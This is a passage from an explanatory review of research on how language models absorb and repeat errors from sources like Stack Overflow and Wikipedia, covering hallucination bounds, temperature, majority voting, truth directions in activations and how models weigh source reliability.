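These disagreements don't show that a third or more of accepted answers are wrong. When two answers both work, the asker may choose the shorter one and the model the more thorough one, without either being mistaken. They can still agree on the best answer when every answer is wrong. The models are also imperfect judges, since even the best one matched human raters at most 76% of the time.

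The low end of that range, 47%, is almost no evidence of agreement because it is close to what guessing would produce. One of the two question sets had 24,496 questions and 53,571 answers, or 2.2 answers per question, and every question had at least two. Picking among those answers at random would match the asker's choice 46 to 50% of the time. The high end, 68%, shows that a model and an asker can agree to some extent on which answer is best.

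None of these studies tested a random sample of all Stack Overflow answers to see whether each one solves the problem it addresses. Their published rates can't be used as an overall error rate or added together, because they cover different languages and kinds of fault, and one answer can have several faults. Claims that Stack Overflow is "31% wrong" or "45% insecure" omit what the percentage was measured on.

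### How well votes and acceptance track correctness

The studies of particular faults do allow a direct comparison between answers with and without the community's approval. In the table, approval means acceptance, except in the API study, which also counts upvotes.

| Study | Posts examined | Fault rate with approval | Fault rate without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2018 | 217,818 Java posts, possible API misuse | 29% | 34% |
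| Fischer and colleagues | 1,429 Java security answers | 45% | 45% |
| Hong and colleagues, DICOS | 668,520 edited C, C++ and Android posts | 1.67% | 1.99% |
| Jallow and Bugiel, DICOS repeat | 1,046,052 edited C, C++ and Android posts | 7.72% | 6.61% |

The difference in API misuse is real, given the sample size, but too small to matter much in practice. Someone who read only accepted or upvoted posts would find a suspect post 29% of the time instead of 31%. Accepted answers were no more secure than the others, with about 45% insecure in both groups (239 of 536 accepted answers and 405 of 893 others). The DICOS results conflict with each other and rely on a tool that may be wrong nine times out of ten.

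Popularity is a poor guide to whether an answer is secure. In the Java study, insecure answers had an average score of 14 and secure ones 5, but a test comparing ranks found no significant difference (p = 0.97), so a few very popular insecure answers must account for the gap in the averages. Page views also averaged higher for insecure answers, at 36,580 against 18,713, but a randomly chosen insecure answer is on a more-viewed page than a randomly chosen secure one only about 55% of the time.

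Reputation may be a slightly better guide to whether an answer is secure than Fischer and colleagues suggest. They warn readers not to rely on trusted users, because 71 of the 208 answers those users wrote (34%) were insecure. But the rate for everybody else works out at 47%. The comparison is shaky, since some users posted the same code several times and another passage of the paper gives 26 of 72 for what seems to be the same group. Across all users, the difference in reputation between those who wrote secure answers and those who wrote insecure ones was negligible.

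Every study in the table concerns faults that an asker can easily overlook, so these results don't show that votes and acceptance are worthless. Acceptance is probably a much better guide to whether the code runs and fits the question. Fischer and colleagues found 65 answers that offered nearly the same code for connecting an Android app to Facebook. Most were on the right topic but couldn't solve the asker's problem, and askers had accepted only 18 of them.

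Acceptance also reflects what the asker knew at the time. Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied answers that a comment had called obsolete and found no case in which the asker had switched their acceptance to a newer answer.

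## Why random errors tend to cancel and shared errors persist

Wikipedia and Stack Overflow both contain errors that a model can learn. But a wrong answer does not prove that a source was wrong, because a model can give wrong answers even when all the text it learned from was correct. Kalai and colleagues show this with a formula for the lowest rate at which a pretrained model can generate errors.

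### Errors without faulty text

The proof divides all plausible texts into valid ones, $V$, and errors, $E$, and assumes that the training text is entirely valid. The model's error rate, $err$, is the probability that a text it generates belongs to $E$. Kalai and colleagues relate this rate to an easier task, judging whether a given text is valid. Half the texts in the judging test come from the same distribution as the training text, and half are errors picked at random. A text counts as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of errors in the set. The share of texts that this rule misjudges is $err_{iiv}$, short for "is it valid". The result is

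$$err \;\ge\; 2\, err_{iiv} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The fraction $|V|/|E|$ is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between how often the model generates texts above the $1/|E|$ threshold and how often those texts occur in the training distribution. Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small because, if there were a gap, scaling those probabilities up or down together would reduce the loss.

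Suppose the only question is a stranger's birthday, and the model's training text doesn't mention it. The best the model can do is give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the rule classifies every date as an error, which is correct for all but the true date. This makes $err_{iiv}$ one half and $\delta$ zero. The formula then gives a minimum error rate of $1 - 1/364$, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.73%.

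A program that looks up answers in a fixed list and outputs "I don't know" for everything else makes no errors, but it predicts text poorly, so its $\delta$ is large. The formula therefore makes errors inevitable only for systems that predict their training text well.

For facts that follow no pattern, the error rate depends on how many of them appear only once. If a large part of a sample consists of facts that occur once, there are probably many more that the sample missed. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, used this idea to prove an earlier bound, and Kalai and colleagues extended it to models that receive questions and may decline to answer. With probability of at least 99%,

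$$err \;\ge\; sr - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6 \ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, $sr$ is the share of them whose question appears exactly once with an answer, and $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. If 20% of a billion birthday examples are of this kind, a calibrated model gets at least 19% wrong. With a million examples, the third term grows to 0.12 and the guaranteed minimum error rate drops to about 8%.

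These guarantees rest on simplifying assumptions. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, notes that one version of Kalai and Vempala's bound becomes uninformative once the corpus is large enough, and that avoiding this requires an extra assumption about the probabilities of facts. The basic relationship still held in the simulations in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), where the error rate rose from about zero roughly in proportion to the share of facts seen once. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples halved the errors in some cases but also made the model less calibrated.

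Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for models to make errors about facts that appear several times in the training data, such as the titles of published books, or about things that follow rules, such as arithmetic. Models get these wrong too, so there must be other causes, possibly including faulty text. Asking a model the same question several times can give a clue to the cause of an error. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, it gave three different wrong dates, which looks like guessing. A model that had learned a wrong date from many pages would probably repeat it.

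### Temperature and faulty text

Kalai and colleagues list "garbage in, garbage out" as a further cause of errors but give it no formal treatment. The simplest account of it is frequency matching, as in the knuckle-cracking example: the model gives each answer about as often as writers do. The temperature setting then changes these proportions. At temperature $T$, an answer with probability $p_i$ gets the new probability

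$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay the same. At 0.5, the formula squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely answer approaches 1, which is equivalent to always choosing that answer (greedy choice).

Sampling at a lower temperature reduces random errors but strengthens shared ones. Suppose 70% of the texts on some question are right and the rest split evenly over three wrong answers. A model that matches these frequencies is wrong 30% of the time at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the probability of the right answer rises to $0.49 / (0.49 + 3 \times 0.01)$, or 94%, and greedy decoding always gives the right answer. If instead 60% of the texts share one wrong answer and 40% are right, the probability of the wrong answer rises to $0.36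 / (0.36 + 0.16)$, or 69%, at temperature 0.5, and greedy decoding always gives the wrong answer.

| Texts on the question | Right answers at temperature 1 | At temperature 0.5 | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% right, three wrong answers at 10% each | 70% | 94% | 100% |
| 30% right, ten wrong answers at 7% each | 30% | 65% | 100% |
| 40% right, one wrong answer at 60% | 40% | 31% | 0% |

Most of the texts in the middle row are wrong, but no single wrong answer is as common as the right one. A model trained on them does better under greedy choice than a model trained on the texts in the last row, even though more of those are right. So even an exact overall error rate for a website would not be enough to predict how many of its errors a model repeats.

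The percentages are exact only for one-token answers, because software applies temperature to each token in turn, and the likeliest first token doesn't always lead to the likeliest whole answer. Finished models may also favor common answers more strongly than the text they learned from, even before anyone lowers the temperature. *The One-Word Census* (2026) collected one-word answers from 105 models in 96 categories, such as vegetables. On average, the most common answer in a category made up 63% of the answers, whereas drawing words in proportion to their frequency in text would have given it 12%. This is only a rough test of frequency matching, because how often a word appears in text differs from how often people would name it when asked for a vegetable. The questions also have no right answer, so the result doesn't measure accuracy.

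### Voting over repeated answers

Developers often have a model answer a question many times and then take the most common answer. The reasoning goes back to the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785: if each vote is right more than half the time and the errors are independent, the majority becomes more and more reliable as votes are added. Repeated answers from one model are seldom independent. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives the effective number of votes as

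$$N_{eff} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the average correlation between the errors of two attempts. At a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts are worth only 2.6 independent ones.

When a model is more likely to give a particular wrong answer than the right one, a vote among more samples is less likely to select the right answer. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that the chance of selecting the right answer falls to zero as the number of samples grows. On the question where 40% of texts are right and 60% share one wrong answer, a single sample is right 40% of the time, a vote among 11 samples about 25% of the time, and a vote among 101 about 2%.

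On the 60/40 question, at least one of those 11 samples is still right 99.6% of the time. *Beyond Sharpening* (2026) sorts errors by what would fix them. A lower temperature fixes some, and a majority vote fixes others. Some need a reference answer to pick out the correct sample. For the rest, every sample is wrong, so the right answer has to come from outside the model. The 60/40 question needs a reference answer because the model can produce the right answer, but the vote counts don't identify it.

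### When a model outperforms the people it learned from

Since greedy choice can remove random errors, a model can be more accurate than everyone whose text it learned from. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, give a formal account. They assume $k$ experts, where expert $i$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$ with probability $f_i(y \mid x)$, and each expert is equally likely to have answered any question in the training text. A model that matches frequencies then learns the average

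$$\bar{f}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

If $R(f)$ is the average score that answers from $f$ receive, the model transcends its experts when $R(\hat{f}) > \max_i R(f_i)$, where $\hat{f}$ is the trained model. At temperature 1 this can't happen. The model's score is the average of the experts' scores, and an average can't exceed the highest of them. At a low enough temperature it can happen, provided that the likeliest answer under $\bar{f}$ scores better than the best expert. Low temperature thus works as a majority vote among the writers. (The paper's temperature formula differs from the one above at intermediate settings, but both select the likeliest answer near zero.)

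For example, suppose ten experts each know a different tenth of a subject and guess at random among four answers on everything else. Each expert is right 32.5% of the time. On any question, one expert knows the answer and nine guess, so averaging across the experts gives the right answer a probability of 32.5% and each wrong answer 22.5%. Always choosing the most probable answer under this average is therefore right every time.

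Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on chess. They trained 50-million-parameter models on games from the website Lichess, leaving out all players above a certain rating. The training data listed only the moves, without board positions or rules. At a temperature of 0.001, models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a level of about 1500. They surpassed their training players only at low temperatures. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched a strong chess engine's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. Most of the benefit came from a few positions where lowering the temperature made a large difference, as one would expect if weak players blunder in different ways at critical moments.

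A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because stronger players vary less in their moves, and the moves in common positions were less varied in that dataset. But the result could also be due to a limit on how well such a small model can play from move lists alone. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that low temperature removes random errors than that less varied moves kept the third model from surpassing its players.

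In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) state that the effect works as long as the experts' errors are uncorrelated. They invented a world of fictional people and places, simulated experts who each knew a fixed share of the facts, and replaced the rest with random errors of a plausible type, such as the wrong country. They then trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on paragraphs by these experts. With 100 experts who each got only 20% of the facts right, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly under greedy decoding. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

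In reality, as Abreu and colleagues acknowledge, people who don't know a subject often share misconceptions about it. They argue that a model can still do better than its sources if people write mostly about what they know. For two experts $a$ and $b$, the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x) - r_b(x))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0$$

where $r_a(x)$ is expert $a$'s expected score on question $x$ and $g(a \mid x)$ is the probability that a text on $x$ comes from $a$. In other words, whoever is better on a question must also tend to write more of the text about it. When simulated experts kept mostly to their own subjects, the model came close to perfect accuracy even though each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. But as described, that experiment still gave each expert random errors, so it doesn't show what happens when most non-experts hold the same false belief and write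 about it often.

### A controlled test with wrong arithmetic

So far we have assumed that training only matches frequencies. If training favored correct answers over equally common wrong ones, shared errors might fade too. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training models from scratch on 5,000 math problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one corpus, the wrong solutions contain random errors, such as $6x + 15 - 4x = 2x + 11$. In another, they follow one false rule for each type of problem, such as $a(b+c) = ab + c$.

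For every problem, Krestnikov listed all the wrong solutions that the error generator could have written, 12 on average in the random corpus, and computed

$$share = \frac{P(correct)}{P(correct) + \sum_i P(false_i)}$$

Half of the solutions in the training text are correct, so a model that only matches frequencies scores exactly 50%, however many wrong solutions are possible. The table compares this score with pair accuracy, the more common measure, which is how often the model assigns the correct solution a higher length-adjusted probability than a particular wrong one.

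| Model size (parameters) | Share, random errors | Pair accuracy, random errors | Share, consistent false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, correct solutions had a 59.0% share against random errors, nine points more than frequency matching would give. The smaller models showed no preference for correct solutions. Small models also give some probability to wrong solutions that never appeared in training, which lowers the share, so their very low shares aren't evidence that they preferred errors. When Krestnikov trained models on similar problems with no errors, the share should have been 100%, but it was 99.7% at 86 million parameters and only 64.1% at 3.5 million. On a second corpus, which did not pair a right and a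 wrong solution for each problem, the preference already appeared at 12 million parameters and reached 59.4% at 86 million.

Models of every size showed no preference for the correct solution over one that followed the consistent false rule. The correct solution's shares, 43.5% to 48.8%, were slightly below 50% mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter, which raises their probability. Among solutions of equal length, the shares were 46.7% to 49.3%.

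Pair accuracy exaggerates the effect because random errors divide their probability among many forms. If a model gives the correct solution 50% probability and spreads the rest evenly over ten wrong ones, it has no preference for correct solutions as a group, but the correct one wins every comparison by 50% to 5%. An earlier version of the paper relied on this measure, and the revised version withdraws several claims the earlier one made. For example, when the wrong solutions followed two false rules in random order instead of one, pair accuracy rose from 47% to 79%, which had seemed to show that training filters out less predictable errors. But the share of probability on correct solutions hardly changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%.

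How probability is divided among wrong answers still affects what a model writes, as in the temperature example. Under greedy choice, 86-million-parameter models solved 52.8% of test problems after training on random errors and 35.5% after training on the consistent rule. Even at 3.5 million parameters, where the share shows no preference for correct solutions, the figures were 31.1% and 20.8%. Much of the protection against random errors may therefore come from the errors disagreeing with each other rather than from training favoring the truth.

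Changing the proportions of right and wrong solutions supports the same conclusion. With four random errors for every correct solution, matching the training frequencies would give correct solutions a 20% share, but the 86-million-parameter models gave them 36.1%. With the consistent rule, a modest majority of false solutions was enough to reverse the models' preference. The smallest models favored the false rule in 72% of pairs when 60% of the training solutions followed it, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. Pair accuracy is a fair measure here because each problem has only one wrong solution.

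### Predictable errors, Wikipedia text and an exception

Whether errors cancel seems to depend on whether a model can predict which one will appear. Krestnikov tested this in larger models, from 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, by scoring them against the same list of about 17.5 possible wrong solutions per problem and varying how errors were chosen from that list for the training text. When errors were chosen at random, correct solutions had a share of 54.5% to 56.8%. When the last digit of one number in the problem determined the error, a learnable pattern, the share fell to between 43.1% and 44.7%. When the error depended on two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share was between 47.6% and 49.2%.

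In a direct comparison at 474 million parameters, the correct solution still had 65.1% of the probability against the particular error in the training text. A share below 50% therefore does not show that these models preferred the false solution. Other wrong solutions also received some of the probability, so the models may have been less sure of the arithmetic. The safer conclusion is that correct solutions lose their small advantage when errors become predictable. Many human errors are predictable in this way. For example, the code that accepts every certificate tends to appear on Stack Overflow when somebody asks about a failed certificate check.

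Krestnikov also ran a version with 20,000 paragraphs from the English Wikipedia. In half of the training text, every name had a fixed replacement, so that "France" always became "Japan" and "Paris" always became "Tokyo". Models of 3.5 to 86 million parameters favored the original paragraph in only 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs, so they did not filter out the consistent replacements. With random replacements, they favored the original in about 70% of pairs. This figure can't be interpreted, because there are so many possible wrong paragraphs that a model with no preference for the truth, matching only frequencies, would favor the original in nearly every pair.

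One consistent error did fare worse than the correct method. In a separate corpus, a false rule added the same constant to the first multiplication in every problem and left the other steps correct. Correct solutions had a share of 55.6% at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. Each problem had only one wrong solution and the lengths matched, so neither of the earlier distortions can explain this. Krestnikov offers no explanation, but the correct steps in the rest of the solution may make the false one harder to learn. In another variant, problems with consistent errors also contained steps that checked the result, and models favored the correct solution in 60.5% to 70.9% of pairs. This fits that idea, though Krestnikov measured only pair accuracy there. If so, a false belief that conflicts with much other writing should survive less well than an isolated one.

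### From small models to large ones

These experiments refute the claim that predicting text always favors the truth, because one clear counterexample is enough. They can't show how often a large commercial model repeats a misconception, and Krestnikov makes no claims about such models. The largest model tested has 3.08 billion parameters, less than half as many as the smaller Olmo 3, and was trained on less than half of its corpus. The preference for correct solutions over random errors did not grow with model size beyond 418 million parameters. This preference may also depend on a model's design. A 413-million-parameter model built like GPT-2 had a share of 51.2%, barely above chance, while a 418-million-parameter model with a newer design reached 56.8%.

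Arithmetic also differs from most web text, because a model that has learned the rules can work out the answer to a new problem but can't work out a footballer's date of birth. Training might therefore favor the truth about isolated facts less than the 59.0% suggests. On the other hand, the correct and false solutions came from equally common texts in the same style, whereas on the web a model can use a text's source and style as clues to its accuracy. Common misconceptions also contradict other pages, while a consistent false rule in a closed set of problems contradicts very little. Large models could therefore do better on shared errors than these small ones. The way random errors split their probability does not depend on model size, so that part of the argument is more likely to hold for large models.

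Large models tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to 15 models and found that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, fewer than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used another set of questions, each with three wrong options. Two models guessing at random would agree on a third of the questions they both got wrong. The tested models agreed more often than that, and one pair of closely related models agreed 97% of the time. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors.

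That is what we would expect if better models have mostly eliminated random errors and kept the shared ones. But models can agree on a wrong answer without having read it anywhere, because some wrong options seem right without a particular piece of knowledge. Models from the same company also share methods and probably data, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that they agreed more on their errors. To separate these causes, researchers have to check what the training text contains or add false statements to it.

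## How models learn which text to trust

Unlike Krestnikov's arithmetic problems, web pages contain many clues to which statements are right. Suppose half of the pages about knuckle cracking come from writers who get other medical facts wrong, and 90% of those pages say it causes arthritis. The other half come from careful writers, and 30% of those pages say the same. Overall, 60% of the pages are wrong, so a model that only counts statements gives "arthritis" a probability of 60% everywhere. A model that can tell the two groups apart predicts the text of both better, and after a few accurate sentences about medicine it gives "arthritis" a probability of only 30%.

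In this section, a model trusts a text if the text changes its answers. A text used in training changes the model's parameters, which can affect its later answers to all users. A text in the prompt, such as a web page the model has just looked up, affects only the current conversation. A model could trust the right texts in one case but not in the other, so experiments on one are only indirect evidence about the other.

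### Why tracking truth lowers the loss

Nobody labels pretraining text as true or false, yet probes often find a direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones across many subjects. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation called the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, which is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat.

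The team checked this on 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event happened. About 2.1% of the events definitely had not. In 0.09% of pairs of events from the same article, both events definitely had not happened, which is about twice the rate expected by chance. The hypothesis is plausible, but this result is only weak evidence that errors cluster, because the labels don't mark journalists' mistakes. An accurate report about a canceled concert tour would contain several events that never happened.

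To see what would follow if it were true, the team invented a language of four-token passages, such as "France Paris Australia Canberra". In a share $\rho$ of the passages, both capitals are correct. In the rest, both are random. A model that ignores the first pair can do no better than give "Canberra" a probability of about $\rho$. A model that checks the first pair can be almost certain of "Canberra" after "France Paris" and spread its probability widely after "France Rome". If there are many possible answers, checking lowers the average loss on the last token by

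$$H(\rho) = -\rho \ln \rho - (1-\rho)\ln(1-\rho)$$

This is 0.69 when half the passages are true and 0.056 when 99% are. A model can therefore benefit from tracking whether a passage is truthful even when most of the text is accurate.

### How a one-layer model does it

Ravfogel and colleagues trained a network with a single layer on this language and worked out how it performs the check. Each token has one direction as an input, $e$, and another as a possible output, $u$. Let $g(x)$ be the correct capital of country $x$. The layer learns a matrix that turns a country $x$ and a stated capital $y$ into a sum of four terms. If all four have equal weight, the sum is

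$$(u_{g(x)} - u_y) + (e_{g^{-1}(y)} - e_x)$$

For "France", the matrix adds the memorized capital, Paris, and subtracts France. For the stated capital, it adds the matching country and subtracts the capital. After "France Paris", these terms cancel, though only partly if the weights differ. After "France Rome", the sum is Paris − France + Italy − Rome, which has a squared length of 4.

The network then rescales its list of numbers to a fixed length, a standard step called layer normalization. If the first pair has canceled out, the prediction for Australia takes up more of that length, and the model is confident of "Canberra". If the pair was false, the numbers that didn't cancel take up some of the length and weaken the prediction, so that in the idealized version "Canberra" only ties with "Paris". The team proved that a flat boundary separates true pairs from false ones after the rescaling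 but not before.

A less restricted version, with 512 subjects and 99% true passages, learned in two phases. Within 1,000 batches of training text, it had memorized the facts and predicted the correct attribute with near certainty, even when the first pair was false. A truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million passages, and at about the same time the model became less certain after a false pair. No truth direction appeared when every passage was true.

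In this mechanism, the "correct" attribute is the one that most often follows a subject in training, whether or not it is true. If most pages on knuckle cracking contain the claim that it causes arthritis, the model memorizes "arthritis", and a page with the correct claim looks false. The mechanism can therefore detect a random error, but when many pages share an error, it may lower the model's confidence on the pages that are right.

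### The same signal in pretrained models

Real models have many layers and learn from far messier text, so Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether they behave as the hypothesis predicts. They had Llama-3-8B complete simple statements about which language a person speaks. When two false statements of the same kind came first, the correct answer was about 4.5 times less likely than after true ones. A probe on the middle and later layers separated true from false statements with over 95% accuracy. Pushing the activations in the "true" direction tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false statements, which shows that the direction affects what the model writes.

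The evidence for two phases is weaker. The team examined saved copies of Pythia-6.9B, an open model, from different points in training. In the table, the entropy gap measures how much more widely the model spreads probability after false statements than after true ones. The probe score is the chance that a probe ranks a random true context above a random false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

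| Training step | Correct completions | Entropy gap | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.219 | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.355 | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.419 | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.518 | 0.83 |

The entropy gap keeps growing after memorization has slowed, but it had already reached over 40% of its final size at step 3,000, when the model could complete only a quarter of the statements. The team suggests that the phases overlap because a real model's training data keeps introducing new facts. The team also found no sign that layer normalization creates the truth direction in Pythia, where the signal builds up gradually over many layers. The small network shows one way a truth direction can arise, and large models probably use others as well.

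### Truthful and untruthful personas

In an earlier explanation focused on writers, *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposed that truthful writers share recognizable features, such as a formal style. A model could then learn one "persona" for truthful writers, covering both the BBC and the New York Times, for example, and another for untruthful writers. It would infer which persona is speaking from the prompt and continue the text accordingly.

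The researchers tested this on Alpaca, an early chat model, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions Lin and colleagues wrote to elicit popular misconceptions. A probe trained on the model's activations after the question, but before any answer, predicted whether the answer would be truthful with an F1 score of about 65%, better than guessing but far from reliable. They then trained Alpaca on true answers to some of the questions and tested it on others. The share of truthful answers rose from 39.0% to 74.4% when scored by an automatic grader, and from 31.7% to 58.0% when the researchers graded the answers themselves. Training on ordinary trivia questions did not produce a similar gain.

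Since the test questions concerned different facts, Alpaca can't have learned the answers from the training examples. It may have learned to answer as a truthful writer would, or it may have learned a habit that works on this test, where the researchers note that "no" is often the right answer. On 83 questions about misconceptions from another collection, the share of truthful answers rose only from 54.2% to 59.4%, well within the margin of error. Training on false answers had a clearer effect, lowering the share to 30.7%.

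Joshi and colleagues also trained small models on equations by simulated writers. For each operator symbol, a writer used either its true meaning or a false one. When some writers were truthful about nearly all operators and others about almost none, the models could predict how a writer would use an operator they had never seen that writer use. When each writer was truthful about a different set of operators, the predictions followed no clear pattern. Probes could read both the true and the false answer from the models' activations, whichever kind of writer the model was imitating. If large models also represent both answers, making a model more truthful may only require changing which one it gives.

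The 2025 result shows that a model doesn't need a recognizable style to develop a truth direction. Passages in the four-token language have no author's name or sign of how carefully they were written, so the only clue is whether the first statement matches what the model has memorized. The result doesn't refute the persona hypothesis, and a model trained on the web could use both kinds of clue. Style is misleading when an error appears in polished prose, while relying on memory fails when most of the training text contains the same error.

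### Learning which source is reliable

Many web pages name their source, which is another clue. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, tested whether a model can learn from its training text which of two sources to follow. They trained GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 fictional chatbots, in which "TechNews" reported one task for each chatbot and "BusinessNews" reported another. For 40 of the chatbots, further texts that named no source supported one of the two descriptions. The researchers then asked about the other 20, for which the model had only the two conflicting reports.

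The model gave the TechNews version for 98% of the remaining chatbots when the further texts had always supported TechNews, 100% when they had supported it 90% of the time, and 92% when they had supported it 75% of the time. With no difference between the sources, it did so for 60%, fairly close to chance. The model therefore applied a source's record to new claims. But this test only required it to recall a description. When the researchers asked it to act like the chatbot that the better source had described, the early results were inconclusive.

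In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) asked whether a source's record of accuracy changes how much a model absorbs from new text. They replaced the names of famous people with random strings and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on questions and answers about those people. Other training texts defined which string stood for whom. Each definition began with one of two meaningless tags, one used only for definitions that matched the answers and the other only for definitions that didn't.

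In a later stage of training, the model received new definitions, each with one of the two tags, but no questions. It learned to predict the text of both sets equally well, but when the researchers asked about the new people, it answered better about those whose definitions had the reliable tag. The earlier training had changed how much the model learned from a definition, apart from how well it predicted the text. The effect was small but consistent over 20 runs. It first became noticeable at a billion parameters and grew with model size.

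One result fits this account poorly. When asked directly whom a string stood for, the model did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag. It may have learned to discount the unreliable source without learning to trust the reliable one more than an unfamiliar one. When the researchers merged both stages into one, the model did better on definitions with the reliable tag than on those with the new one.

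### Polished errors and clumsy truths

Later work confirmed that models pick up such clues, and showed where they can go wrong. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) wrote two conflicting biographies for each of 1,000 fictional people. One woman, for instance, was born in Nanjing in 2012 in one version and in Paris in 1803 in the other. The two versions differed in style and appeared equally often. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B on both, then counted how often it gave the first version's facts a higher probability than the second's.

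| Styles in conflict | Share of facts where the first style won |
|---|---|
| Newspaper against novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report against novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper against social media | 60.7% |
| Good against poor spelling | 59.5% |

The preference is moderate and uneven. For birth dates, the model preferred the newspaper-style version to the novel-style one 80.1% of the time, but for what a person had studied, good spelling made no difference to its preference. It preferred the newspaper version about as often when the test sentences imitated a novel, so it wasn't simply matching their style. Among Pythia models, the preference for newspaper style over social media style grew with model size.

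Formal text is probably more accurate on average, so favoring it is a reasonable rule of thumb. But this gives a polished error an advantage over a correct but clumsy post. Many of the mistakes described in earlier sections are in well-written Wikipedia articles or popular Stack Overflow answers, while a correction may be a hasty comment. The experiment used only fictional biographies, so it doesn't show how often style determines whether a model believes a real fact or a real error.

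Li and colleagues suggest that models prefer whatever kind of text has agreed with the rest of their training data. To test this, they added neutral biographies that supported one version or the other for some of the people. When the support was equal, the preference for newspaper style disappeared for the remaining people as well. When nine in ten of the added texts supported the novels, the model came to prefer novels. The same method produced preferences between invented newspapers, and even between low and high volume numbers of the same publication. These results extend Berglund and colleagues' finding to less obvious clues. They also mean that a model may learn to trust a source that repeats common misconceptions, because such a source may agree closely with the rest of the web.

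### Judging sources in a prompt

When an assistant searches the web, it receives documents and often their addresses. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, tested whether models then ignore bad sources. They had GPT-4o write documents about fictional agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources ranging from Encyclopædia Britannica to fan fiction, and labeled each with a matching web address. They told the models to disregard untrustworthy documents. The table gives the error rates when the bad source was fan fiction and the good source, if included, was Britannica.

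| Task and error | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only fan fiction has an answer, and the model doesn't decline | 99.8% | 71.3% | 96.7% | 99.8% |
| The sources conflict, and the model doesn't give Britannica's answer | 24.3% | 6.7% | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| The model writes a summary, and the fan fiction influences it | 29.5% | 6.7% | 33.5% | 48.7% |

OpenAI's o3 nearly always chose the better source when two conflicted, and nearly always used the bad source when it had no other. It can evidently tell the two apart but seems to have difficulty leaving out an available answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro once wrote that fan fiction is "not a factual source" and then included a grant program from the story in its summary. Results were worse for real news articles, whose styles differ less. With a made-up detail inserted into pairs of articles from Reuters and unreliable sites,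 GPT-4o failed to give the Reuters version 28.8% of the time and Gemini 24.0%.

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, used real news sites and a finer measure. In their benchmark, Learn2Discern, they ask a model a question with a numerical answer, then tell it that one of the sites gives another figure, which may be correct or off by a factor of two or three, and ask again. They ran nearly 670,000 such trials on 13 models with 132 sites. They defined source discernment as the correlation between how far a model moves its answer and how reliable experts consider the site. A score of 1 would be perfect, and 0 means reliability makes no difference.

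The best score was 0.06, and GPT-5 scored 0.03. Across all models, a site's popularity had about twice as much influence as its reliability, though both had very little. Larger and newer models were no better at weighing sources, but they were better at moving towards correct figures and resisting wrong ones. GPT-5 kept 92% of its initially correct answers when shown a wrong figure. The researchers assigned figures to sites at random, so reliable sites were wrong as often as unreliable ones, and ignoring reliability didn't reduce a model's accuracy in this test. But no model could know that from a single trial, so the low scores still show that the site's name had almost no effect.

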